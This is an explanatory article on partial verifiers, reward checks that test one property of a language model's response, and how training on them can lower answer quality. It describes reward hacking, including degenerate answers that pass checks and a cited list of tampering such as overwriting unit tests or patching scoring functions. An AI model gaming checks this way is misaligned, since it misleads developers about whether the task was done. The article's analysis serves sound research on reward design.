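# Partial verifiers: rewards that check one property of a response and ignore the rest

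## What does a partial verifier check, and what does it leave unscored?

A partial verifier is a program that checks one property of a language model's response, such as its length, a required keyword or its final answer, and does not score anything else. Developers use partial verifiers to grade models on benchmarks. They also use the results as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

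Take the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue, in under 60 words, using the word 'scatter' twice." The opening words are the request, the task that the user wants done. The word limit and the keyword are constraints, which limit the form of the answer. A few lines of code can test both constraints:

```
def check(response):
    words = [w.strip(".,;:!?").lower() for w in response.split()]
    short_enough  = len(words) < 60
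    keyword_twice = words.count("scatter") == 2
    return short_enough and keyword_twice
```

Here is a response that passes:

Sunlight contains all colours. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more strongly than long ones, so blue light reaches us from every part of the sky, while red light passes mostly straight through.

And here is another:

> Scatter scatter.

The function returns the same verdict for both responses because its only input is the response. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the verifier for the i-th constraint as v_i(c_i, y), where c_i is the constraint, y is the response and the output is 1 or 0. The request, x, is not an input, so a mistake about the sky cannot lower a response's score. The check has low coverage, meaning that it takes into account very little of what makes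 a response good.

A failed check still means something. An answer of 80 words has broken the user's instruction whatever its other merits. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this situation one-sided verifiability: the program tests a necessary condition for a correct response, not a sufficient one. They describe it with two conditional probabilities. Let r be the program's verdict and r* the truth about whether the response is correct. Then

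```
q_neg = Pr(r* = 0 | r = 0)    the share of rejected responses that are wrong
q_pos = Pr(r* = 0 | r = 1)    the share of accepted responses that are wrong
```

A one-sided check has a q_neg close to 1 and a q_pos too large to ignore. The value of q_pos depends on the responses as well as the program. If a model always makes an honest attempt at the sky question, most of the responses that pass the check above will be decent. If the model always answers "Scatter scatter", q_pos is 1, even though the code is the same.

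What goes unscored differs from one kind of check to the next.

| Check | What the program reads | What leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | The number of words in the text | Whether the words form sentences or bear on the request |
| Keyword | How often a given string occurs | Whether the word does any work where it stands |
| Format pattern | Whether the text parses as JSON, or has the right number of bullet points | Whether the fields and bullet points hold anything true or relevant |
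| Final-answer match | The last number or marked answer, set against an answer key | The reasoning before it |
| Unit test | A program's output on a fixed list of inputs | Its behaviour on every other input, and whether anyone could maintain it |

The checks in the last two rows cover much more of what a user wants than the checks on form in the first three. Someone who asks for the value of an integral, for example, mostly wants the value. Even so, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that an outcome check in mathematics or code can reward a right answer but cannot reward the right reasons for it.

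### Misjudgement, tampering and omission

People use "the verifier failed" for some quite different events, and the remedies have little in common.

A verifier sometimes misjudges the property it tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from a probability problem whose answer key had 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) traces such errors to hand-written rules about which expressions count as equal. These rules fail when a model writes a unit differently or uses an equivalent form that nobody foresaw. The fix for both wrongful rejections (false negatives) and wrongful acceptances (false positives) is a better checker.

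A model can also tamper with the check or its surroundings. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists the known forms: models overwrite unit tests, patch scoring functions, delete assertions, or force a program to exit early to get a pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, treats tampering as a separate way for errors to enter the training loop, distinct from wrong answer keys, bad answer extraction and faults in the checker itself. Tampering requires access, so the remedy is to remove that access. A coding agent that works in the same directory as its tests may have this access, but a model whose finished text goes to a word counter on another machine does not.

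The program that scored "Scatter scatter" counted the words correctly and found the keyword twice, and nobody changed its code. The problem is what it does not check. Helff and colleagues likewise distinguish overt manipulation from exploiting "what the verifier fails to enforce". Debugging cannot help because there is no bug. Either the program has to check more, or something else has to score the rest of the response.

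Whether a verifier's error is a misjudgement or an omission depends on what one thinks the check is for. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive relative to the reward that the designer intends. They note that this already involves a choice, since a designer who wants valid reasoning must count a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive. By that standard, "Scatter scatter" is also a false positive for anyone who wanted an explanation. The distinction is still useful because it helps a developer decide whether to fix the program or add to it. It also exposes an assumption in the formal account above. Xu and colleagues take q_neg to equal 1 by construction for unit tests and constraint checks, because these test necessary conditions. That holds only if the program checks its own property correctly, which it sometimes won't with free-form text.

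### IFEval and IFBench

Much of the work on partial verifiers uses two benchmarks that append constraints to requests. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Google, introduced the older one, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They collected 25 templates for what they call verifiable instructions, where a simple, deterministic program can decide whether a response complied. Some templates have blanks to fill in, such as a minimum number of words, a list of forbidden words, a number of bullet points or a closing phrase. Others require the whole response to be in lower case, in JSON or free of commas.

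From these the team built 541 prompts. They added one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base prompt, used a language model to remove combinations that made no sense and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand. In one published example, the question is "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" and the response must include the name, location and year within a limit of 487 words. The word limit is the verifiable instruction. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but a response of the same length with a different man, city and year would also pass the word-count check.

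IFEval has a strict and a loose way of scoring. Strict scoring tests the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can be too harsh. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the markdown asterisks make a plain string match fail, though any reader would say the model complied. Loose scoring tests eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. Removing the first line allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it may also let a response that exceeds its word limit pass by making it shorter. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one. They report both scores as the share of individual instructions followed and as the share of prompts in which the model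 followed every instruction.

All this care goes into misjudgement. Neither way of scoring brings the request into the calculation.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench because they thought models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints in seven categories (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy). The constraints are much stranger than IFEval's. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, another requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and a third requires two declarative sentences for every question. The requests mostly come from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT. In the basic setting, the model receives the request and the constraint together. In a second setting, the model has already answered the request,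 and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. Strict and loose scoring work much as in IFEval.

IFBench's annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, and the team tried to exclude prompts where a model could satisfy only one of the two. A response that satisfies both should therefore exist, even if it is hard to write. How much of the task a check can cover varies by item. One "custom" item asks the model to count from 10 to 50 and print only the multiples of 7. The request and constraint are nearly the same there, so a check of the output could cover nearly everything. A "copy" item tells the model to output a given sentence and "ignore all other requests", so answering the request would be a mistake. For most other constraints, including the emoji and alphabet ones, IFBench doesn't score the explanation, recipe or story that the user asked for.

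### Programs, judges and reward models

Developers have good reasons to accept a partial check. A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, while human graders are slow, expensive and prone to disagree. Graders also need a clear standard, which some instructions lack. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "write with a funny tone", where nobody can say exactly what counts as compliance, as they can with a word count. Gupta and Joshi add that people have widely assumed programmatic rewards are hard to game.

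The main automatic alternative is the LLM judge, a language model that grades a response using the prompt and a set of instructions. Any competent judge should give "Scatter scatter" a low score. Pyatkin and colleagues ask their judge for a whole number from 1 to 10 that reflects helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. They remove the constraint from the prompt they show it, so that the score reflects how well the response answers the request. Yoon and colleagues use nearly the same wording to measure what they call response quality, and measure constraint satisfaction separately with programs.

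Model judges provide that coverage, but every verdict requires running another model, and the verdict can change with the choice of judge. A judge may also have biases that a word counter cannot have. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that when a judge returns a single pass or fail, a response that meets some of the requirements gets the same label as one that meets none. Some developers combine scripts and model judges. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a hybrid in which scripts check format and length, a language model checks criteria such as style and coherence, and a response must pass every item. The paper still treats the combined verdict as a proxy for doing the task.

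A reward model is a third kind of grader and has a longer history in training. Developers train it on pairs of responses, each labeled with the one that a person or another AI system preferred. It then gives any new response one overall score. That score covers many properties, but it is unclear exactly which, because they depend on the preferences in the training data and are not specified in code.

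### From score to reward

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that benchmark scores and training rewards pose the same measurement problem, since each is a proxy for something nobody measures directly. A benchmark check with low coverage misleads whoever reads the score, while using the same check as a reward trains the model to give more of the responses that pass it.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name for this use: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the standard objective from training on human preferences and put a program in the place of the reward model. With the prompt split into request x and constraint c, the objective for a constraint check is

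```
maximise   E[ v(c, y) ]  −  β · KL( π_θ(· | x, c) ‖ π_ref(· | x, c) )
```

Here π_θ is the policy, the model being trained, and y is a response sampled from it. The expectation E averages the verifier's reward v over such responses. In *Tülu 3*, a response earns 10 if it passes and 0 if it does not. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Lambert and colleagues tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 in their main experiments, while Pyatkin and colleagues removed the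 penalty by setting β to zero when they started from models with no earlier instruction training.

In this formula, only the KL penalty depends on the request. It partly protects the answer, because the reference policy usually produced some explanation of the sky. But it measures distance from the reference policy regardless of quality, so it penalizes an unusually good explanation as much as nonsense that the reference policy would have produced equally rarely.

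*Tülu 3* optimised this objective with an algorithm called PPO. Much of the later work uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The training set for *Tülu 3* had 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program compared the model's final answer with a key. The other 14,973 combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval's templates. Lambert and colleagues define the reward as given for a "correct" response, which means that the answer is right for the mathematics problems but only that the constraint is met for the other prompts.

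Pyatkin and colleagues extended the method to prompts with up to six constraints and named it IF-RLVR. Their reward is a weighted sum with one term per constraint. Yoon and colleagues use a plain average, (1/n) Σ v_i(c_i, y). Under that average, a reply to the sky prompt that stays under 60 words but never mentions "scatter" gets one half, while the reply "Scatter scatter" gets the full reward of 1 because it meets both constraints.

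## Why does rewarding one property lower the others?

A reward that ignores the quality of an explanation can still lower it, because training makes whole responses more or less likely rather than acting on one property at a time. Rewarding a response for one property therefore reinforces its other properties too. If the responses that pass a check tend to be worse answers than the ones that fail it, making passing responses more common also makes worse answers more common.

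### How GRPO scores a group of responses

GRPO turns each reward into a number called the advantage. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. In the version that appears in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the advantage of response i in a group of M responses to the same prompt is

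```
A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

μ = (1/M) Σ r_j                      the group's mean reward
σ = sqrt( (1/M) Σ (r_j − μ)² )       its standard deviation
```

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the prompt about the blue sky, and two of them pass the check on length and keyword. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer gets about −0.58. The calculation uses only whether each answer passed. A decent explanation and "Scatter scatter" both get +1.73 if they pass, while a very good explanation that runs to 61 words gets the same −0.58 as gibberish that fails the check.

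If all eight answers pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The check then contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers are all excellent or all "Scatter scatter". *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) updates the model only on samples with a nonzero advantage, so it leaves such answers out. So when a model always passes with poor answers, the reward does nothing to move it back towards good ones.

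The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers to a prompt pass or nearly all fail. If seven of eight answers pass, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.65. If that answer ran two words over the limit but was the only proper explanation in the group, training pushes the model away from it more strongly than it pushes the model toward any of the other seven.

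Whether all this raises or lowers quality depends on how quality and passing go together in the responses that the model currently samples. Write v for the verdict (1 or 0), Q for quality and p for the pass rate. Then the passing responses differ in average quality from all the responses by

```
E[Q | v = 1] − E[Q]  =  Cov(v, Q) / p
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when good answers pass more often than bad ones and negative when they pass less often. If passing is unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and favouring the passing responses doesn't change average quality. If the covariance is negative, favouring them lowers average quality.

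Constraints on form can easily produce a negative covariance. Suppose a model is told to end every sentence with an emoji and remembers to do so in 95% of sentences. A one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time, but a ten-sentence answer passes only about 60% of the time, if the slips are independent. The longer answer may be a much better explanation, but it earns the reward less often because it has more sentences in which the model can forget the emoji.

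### A model with two ways of answering

A small example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model responds to a certain kind of prompt with either a full answer or a thin one that meets the constraint and does little else.

| | Full answers | Thin answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 90% | 10% |
| Pass rate | 20% | 90% |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 8 | 2 |

Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are full, and 180 of those pass. The other 100 are thin, and 90 of those pass. If we keep only the 270 passing responses, the thin share rises from a tenth to a third, and mean quality drops from 7.4 to 6.0. The full responses are as good as before, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

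Now suppose a developer trains the model to produce the two kinds of answer in these new proportions, then samples and filters again. Each round multiplies the odds of a thin answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

| Rounds of filtering | Thin share | Pass rate | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 68% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 91% | 84% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 2.1 |

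A policy that can choose only between the two strategies and maximises its pass rate ends up always using the thin one, with a 90% pass rate and a quality of 2. Each percentage point of probability moved from full to thin raises the pass rate by 0.7 points, so the pass rate keeps rising until the policy never uses the full strategy.

GRPO shifts the policy in the same direction, but in smaller steps. In a large group sampled from the starting mixture, thin answers have an average advantage of +1.42 and full answers −0.16. A fifth of the full answers pass and get a positive advantage, but the negative advantages of the rest outweigh theirs, so full answers become less likely overall.

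The KL penalty limits the shift, and a larger penalty weight, β, limits it more. With a reward of 1 for a pass, the policy that best trades off reward against penalty has thin-to-full odds of (1/9)·exp(0.7/β). At β = 0.1, the top of the main range in *Tülu 3*, 99% of answers would be thin. *Tülu 3* also uses a larger reward, which would make the penalty relatively weaker. Keeping the thin share at one third would require a β of about 0.47.

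The example's most important assumption is that full answers never become more likely to pass. In real training, the model can also learn to count its words or include the emoji while still explaining the sky, and most constraints allow a response that both passes and answers fully. If full answers passed more than 90% of the time, the same pressure would favour them, and the policy would end up giving only full answers, with a quality of 8.

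A model that learns the constraint quickly could avoid the slide into thin answers, but a slower one may be giving mostly thin answers before it has learned the constraint. By the fourth round in the table, only about one in six groups of eight responses contains a full answer, so GRPO has few full answers to learn from. The example does not show which outcome is typical.

It also gives every full answer a quality of 8, whether or not it passes. In practice, shortening an explanation to under 60 words might make it tighter and better, or it might remove detail. Losing detail would lower quality even if the model didn't shift to thin answers. Real models also have many more than two ways of answering, some of which may pass often and read well.

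### Selection without training

A developer can use the same check without training the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses and the developer returns the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this method with training and with automatic prompt rewriting. Selection can only return responses that the unchanged model produces, and a known bound limits how far it shifts the distribution of outputs. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples.

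In the two-strategy model with n = 8, at least one of the eight responses passes 92% of the time. The returned answer is thin 31% of the time, and mean quality is about 6.2. Taking more samples lowers quality towards 6.0 but no further, because a pass/fail check cannot rank one passing response above another. Selection therefore gets a slightly higher pass rate than the wholly thin policy and three times the quality, but it uses eight times as much computation per answer.

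Selection produces a milder form of the effect here because the score has only two values, but the effect can be much stronger with a graded score. Wahi works through a model with five possible outputs, in which the score ranks the three common outputs correctly but gives its two highest marks to rare outputs of poor quality. As the number of samples grows, true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, first rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.68, because selection finds better answers among the common outputs. It then falls towards 0.10, because a larger pool is more likely to include the rare output that the score overrates most. The probabilities in the example imply that quality peaks at eight samples and is below its starting value by a hundred.

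In a second version of the example, the score overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and quality falls from the start. Wahi concludes that no method is safest in every case, and that a well-constrained training run can do less harm than aggressive selection with a poor verifier. The numbers are invented, like those in the two-strategy model, so the example shows what can happen but not how often it does.

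### Piece rates and fixed wages

Economists met the same problem in contracts between employers and workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, open with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and drop practice in writing and speaking, to drill what the tests covered. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates, who are paid by the number of items they make, may produce more items of worse quality or neglect the machines.

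In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer B(t₁, t₂). Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α times the measured output. The rate that is best for the two parties together is

```
α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))
```

Subscripts stand for derivatives, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² here is the noise in the measurement. In the numerator, B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task. The formula subtracts from it the value of the unmeasured effort that the worker gives up to do this, since C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of t₂ lost for each extra unit of t₁.

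The result depends on the sign of C₁₂. It is positive when work on one task makes work on the other harder, as it does when both take up the same hours. The best rate then shrinks, and can reach zero or go negative. When C₁₂ is negative, the tasks help each other, and the employer should pay more for the measured one. So the theory predicts that rewarding a measured task damages the others only when the tasks compete for effort.

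Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example of the competing case, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The result also assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work without a bonus. A language model that already answers requests well before reinforcement learning is in a comparable position, because it starts out supplying the unrewarded quality and may supply less of it once something else is rewarded.

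Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, likewise finds that a contract based on something other than the employer's objective generally gives the wrong incentives, even to a worker who is indifferent to risk. How well such a contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective, a relationship similar to the covariance above. Prendergast's (1999) review in the *Journal of Economic Literature* reports that empirical studies had found workers responding to incentive contracts in this way.

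The theory does not automatically apply to language models, because a model does not get tired or run out of time. But the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, so thin answers can become more likely only if other answers become less likely. Under a 60-word limit, each keyword also leaves fewer words for the explanation. Many constraints, though, barely restrict the rest of the answer, and a response with a required closing phrase or a title in capitals still has plenty of room for a good explanation.

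Some scored properties also depend on unscored ones. A model that reasons better about an integral will get its value right more often, so a reward for the value may improve the reasoning too. In this case, C₁₂ is negative. But knowing why the sky is blue doesn't help a model remember the emoji.

### Two proofs about AI systems

Two papers go beyond the analogy and try to prove that incomplete rewards do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a robot that changes the state of a world with L attributes, all of which a person cares about. The robot's reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. The paper makes these assumptions:

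- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The reward is continuous and always rises with each attribute that it includes.
- The robot optimises completely, pushing the reward as close to its maximum as the world allows.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. To prove this, they suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could then lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

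That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it is not. If moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some missing attribute can fall low enough, then optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Under this limit, an even split among the four yields a utility of 20, while putting everything into revenue and engagement yields about 14 if the other two stop at zero. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, and in their simulation,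 utility rises at first and then drops as optimisation continues.

For a word counter, the assumption that reward can always rise fails on a single response. Answers of 59 and 20 words both score 1, so once a response passes, lowering its quality further cannot raise its reward, and the swap in the proof does not work. The assumption is more plausible for the pass rate over many prompts, which can usually go a little higher. The two-strategy policy behaves as the first theorem describes, with quality falling as the pass rate rises until quality reaches its floor of 2, but only because the example prevents full answers from improving. If the model can learn to pass every time with good answers, quality stops falling well above the floor. Real training runs also never optimise completely.

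But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small increases in reward make the person better off if the robot wastes no resources and the reward covers the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources each one requires. These conditions probably hold when someone asks for the value of an integral and the reward checks the final answer, but probably not when someone asks about the sky and the model was trained on emoji placement.

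Wang and Huang (2026) make the more sweeping claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They call reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and say it follows from axioms no alignment researcher should find deniable. Four of these support the main result: quality has several dimensions (N), the evaluation covers fewer (K), the system responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. A fifth, about combinations of tools, supports a separate argument that coverage shrinks as AI agents get more tools.

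The proof also needs a model of behaviour. Each dimension of quality depends only on the effort that goes into it, with diminishing returns, and the efforts add up to at most a fixed budget. The system acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

```
scored dimension:      λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i
unscored dimension:    (1 − λ)·w_i
```

Here w_i is how much the designer values dimension i, and r_i is that dimension's weight in the reward. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the system has already taken on. Unscored dimensions get the smallest weight relative to their true value. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions therefore receive less effort than they would under the ideal allocation, and that overall quality is lower than it could be.

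For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is 0.5, and the reward weight and effort budget are both 1. An even split of effort would maximize total quality, but the system puts 80% into the scored dimension and 20% into the other. Compared with the even split, quality in the unscored dimension falls from 0.71 to 0.45, while total quality falls only from 1.41 to 1.34.

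The algebra is correct, but it does not show that quality falls during training. It compares the trained model's allocation of effort with the ideal one, and the model may not have been near that ideal before reinforcement learning. If it had been putting 10% of its effort into the unscored dimension, moving to 20% would be an improvement, even though 20% is still below the ideal.

The inevitability of the distortion also depends on the behavioural model, which goes well beyond the axioms. In that model, effort on one dimension never helps another, which settles in advance whether tasks compete, a condition Holmstrom and Milgrom left open. Wang and Huang acknowledge that real dimensions can be correlated. They say this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some unscored dimensions are imperfectly correlated with the scored ones, but they don't prove it.

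A further problem with Wang and Huang's argument is that an evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality can still reward every dimension. They argue that a reward model with a single overall score covers just one dimension, however much goes into producing it. But if the score is the sum of all the qualities, each weighted as the designer values it, then every r_i equals w_i, and their own formula gives the ideal allocation. Wahi makes the general point that a single score can order the possible outputs perfectly, so compression by itself does not prove that hacking must occur. Reducing quality to one number is harmful when the number leaves something out or weighs it wrongly. Real reward models may well have these flaws, but no axiom guarantees that they do.

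Partial verifiers are the case that fits the theory best, because a word counter gives the explanation zero weight. But a pass/fail check softens the result. Once a response passes, more effort on the constraint adds no reward, so a system of the kind in the model would put in just enough effort to pass and divide the rest in the proportions the designer wants. The loss would be the effort needed to pass, which is very little for a keyword and a great deal when every word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

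That milder conclusion holds only if the (1 − λ)·w_i term, the system's existing tendency to answer well, survives training. Nothing in a constraint reward maintains that tendency, and in the two-strategy example it shrinks each round. So it does not follow that a decline is inevitable for language models, but one is a real possibility whenever thin answers pass more often than full ones. One can check for this before training by sampling responses and comparing the quality of those that pass with those that fail.

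## Did response quality fall when models were trained on checkable constraints?

Response quality fell in most published experiments that compared a model before and after training on checkable constraints. It fell a lot when the model learned to satisfy many more constraints. The main exception is *Tülu 3*, whose final models improved only slightly at satisfying constraints and scored no lower on a test of general chat.

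Three of the studies started from the same model, which makes their results easier to compare. It was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which had been fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses.

### One starting model, two outcomes

Lambert and colleagues gave this model its last stage of training on the mixture of constraint prompts and mathematics problems described earlier. Pyatkin and colleagues later trained the same DPO model on constraint prompts alone, many of which contained several constraints.

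| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Final Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 is the most informative column on response quality. Its prompts reflect ordinary chatbot use, and a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected so that longer answers don't gain an unfair advantage. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

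The final Tülu 3 model improved slightly on both constraints and chat, as did the 70B version, which rose from 82.6 to 83.2 on IFEval and from 49.6 to 49.8 on AlpacaEval 2. These results show that a developer can include a constraint reward in a training mixture without visible damage, but not that the reward is harmless, because Lambert and colleagues chose which model to keep. They evaluated the 8B model every 100 steps and picked the checkpoint that did best on IFEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of their other 8B runs reached 84.8 on IFEval or 89.4 on GSM8K, but these models tended to do worse on other benchmarks, which lowered their overall average.

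An appendix to *Tülu 3* gives hand-picked examples of what optimizing too hard could look like, without reporting how often such outputs occurred. Several of the prompts ask for the length of a pen and add a constraint. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.01, the lowest value tried in these runs, the model satisfied the verifier with text that Lambert and colleagues say has no meaningful content. With β at 0.1, it mostly gave sensible answers, such as 14 to 15.5 cm, but it answered a request for five paragraphs with only the placeholders "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5".

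IF-RLVR pushed the same starting model much further. The model gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, whose constraints do not appear in the training data. But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, a loss of more than a third of its wins. Preference training had earlier raised that score from 12.4 to 33.5, so IF-RLVR undid more than half of the gain. Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" other evaluations such as AlpacaEval 2. That is accurate for GSM8K and MMLU, which fell by one and two points, but understates the drop on AlpacaEval 2. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and arithmetic while getting worse at writing answers that users would want.

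We cannot tell from the two runs how much quality falls for a given gain in constraint satisfaction. They differ in the training algorithm, the number of constraints per prompt, the share of mathematics and how the developers chose a checkpoint, and any of these could have affected the results. There is some evidence that the content of the reward made a difference. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the reward, the trained model's final AlpacaEval 2 score was 31.6, though it also improved much less on constraints.

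GPT-4.1 also judged response quality on the constraint benchmarks themselves, with only the request as context. On both IFEval and IFBench, it scored the starting model's responses higher than the trained model's, although the trained model satisfied more constraints according to the programs that check them.

The quality evidence in this study comes from one starting model. IF-RLVR also raised constraint scores for other chat models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which went from 74.7 to 89.1 on IFEval, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not give AlpacaEval scores for these. They do report an AlpacaEval score of only 1.1 for the Qwen2.5 7B base model after IF-RLVR. This does not show a decline, because the base model had no prior chat training and could not be tested in its original form, so there is no earlier score to compare.

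### Five models before and after

The broadest comparison so far is an October 2026 preprint by Yoon and colleagues. They trained five configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), and the verifiers' scores were the only reward. They trained most configurations on the full data four times.

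The team then tested each model on IFBench before and after training, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five configurations, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration, including from 3.98 to 2.16 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking.

A score of 4.51 was already low. The starting models failed most of the constraints and gave mediocre answers to the requests, so the decline was from mediocre to worse. Yoon and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, which shows how much a finished model's score varies but not how much a second training run would differ from the first. The result had the same direction in five configurations from two model families, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated training runs.

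IFBench separates the two scores, but a user wants one response that does both things. Yoon and colleagues therefore also used three benchmarks in which a grader checks a response against a list of criteria, some about the constraints and others about the substance:

- AdvancedIF has criteria written by experts. It gives the share of responses that meet all their criteria and the share of individual criteria met.
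- FollowBench adds constraints over five levels of difficulty and summarizes the results in three ways.
- ComplexBench combines constraints in more complicated ways, such as "if the text is about A, do B". It scores word usage, meaning, usefulness and format separately.

Across nine metrics and five configurations, the model trained with IF-RLVR beat its starting model in 14 of 45 comparisons.

| Configuration | Metrics improved, out of 9 | ComplexBench usefulness | ComplexBench format |
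|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 2 | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

The count of 14 out of 45 needs some care because the metrics within a benchmark often score the same responses, so the comparisons are far from independent, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between evaluations. The pattern across metrics is more informative. The format score, which is closest to what the verifiers rewarded, rose in four of the five configurations, while the scores for word usage, meaning and usefulness fell in all five. Results were mixed on the other two benchmarks, where Qwen3-4B in thinking mode improved on every metric.

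### Is lower quality the unavoidable price of a constraint?

The quality scores in IFBench may have fallen because the models learned to obey the constraints, many of which make even the best possible answer worse. For example, nobody can write a good explanation of relativistic speed if every word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A model that obeys this constraint will write something stilted and can score lower than a model that ignores it and writes a normal explanation. The judge is given only the request, without the constraint, so it can't take the constraint into account.

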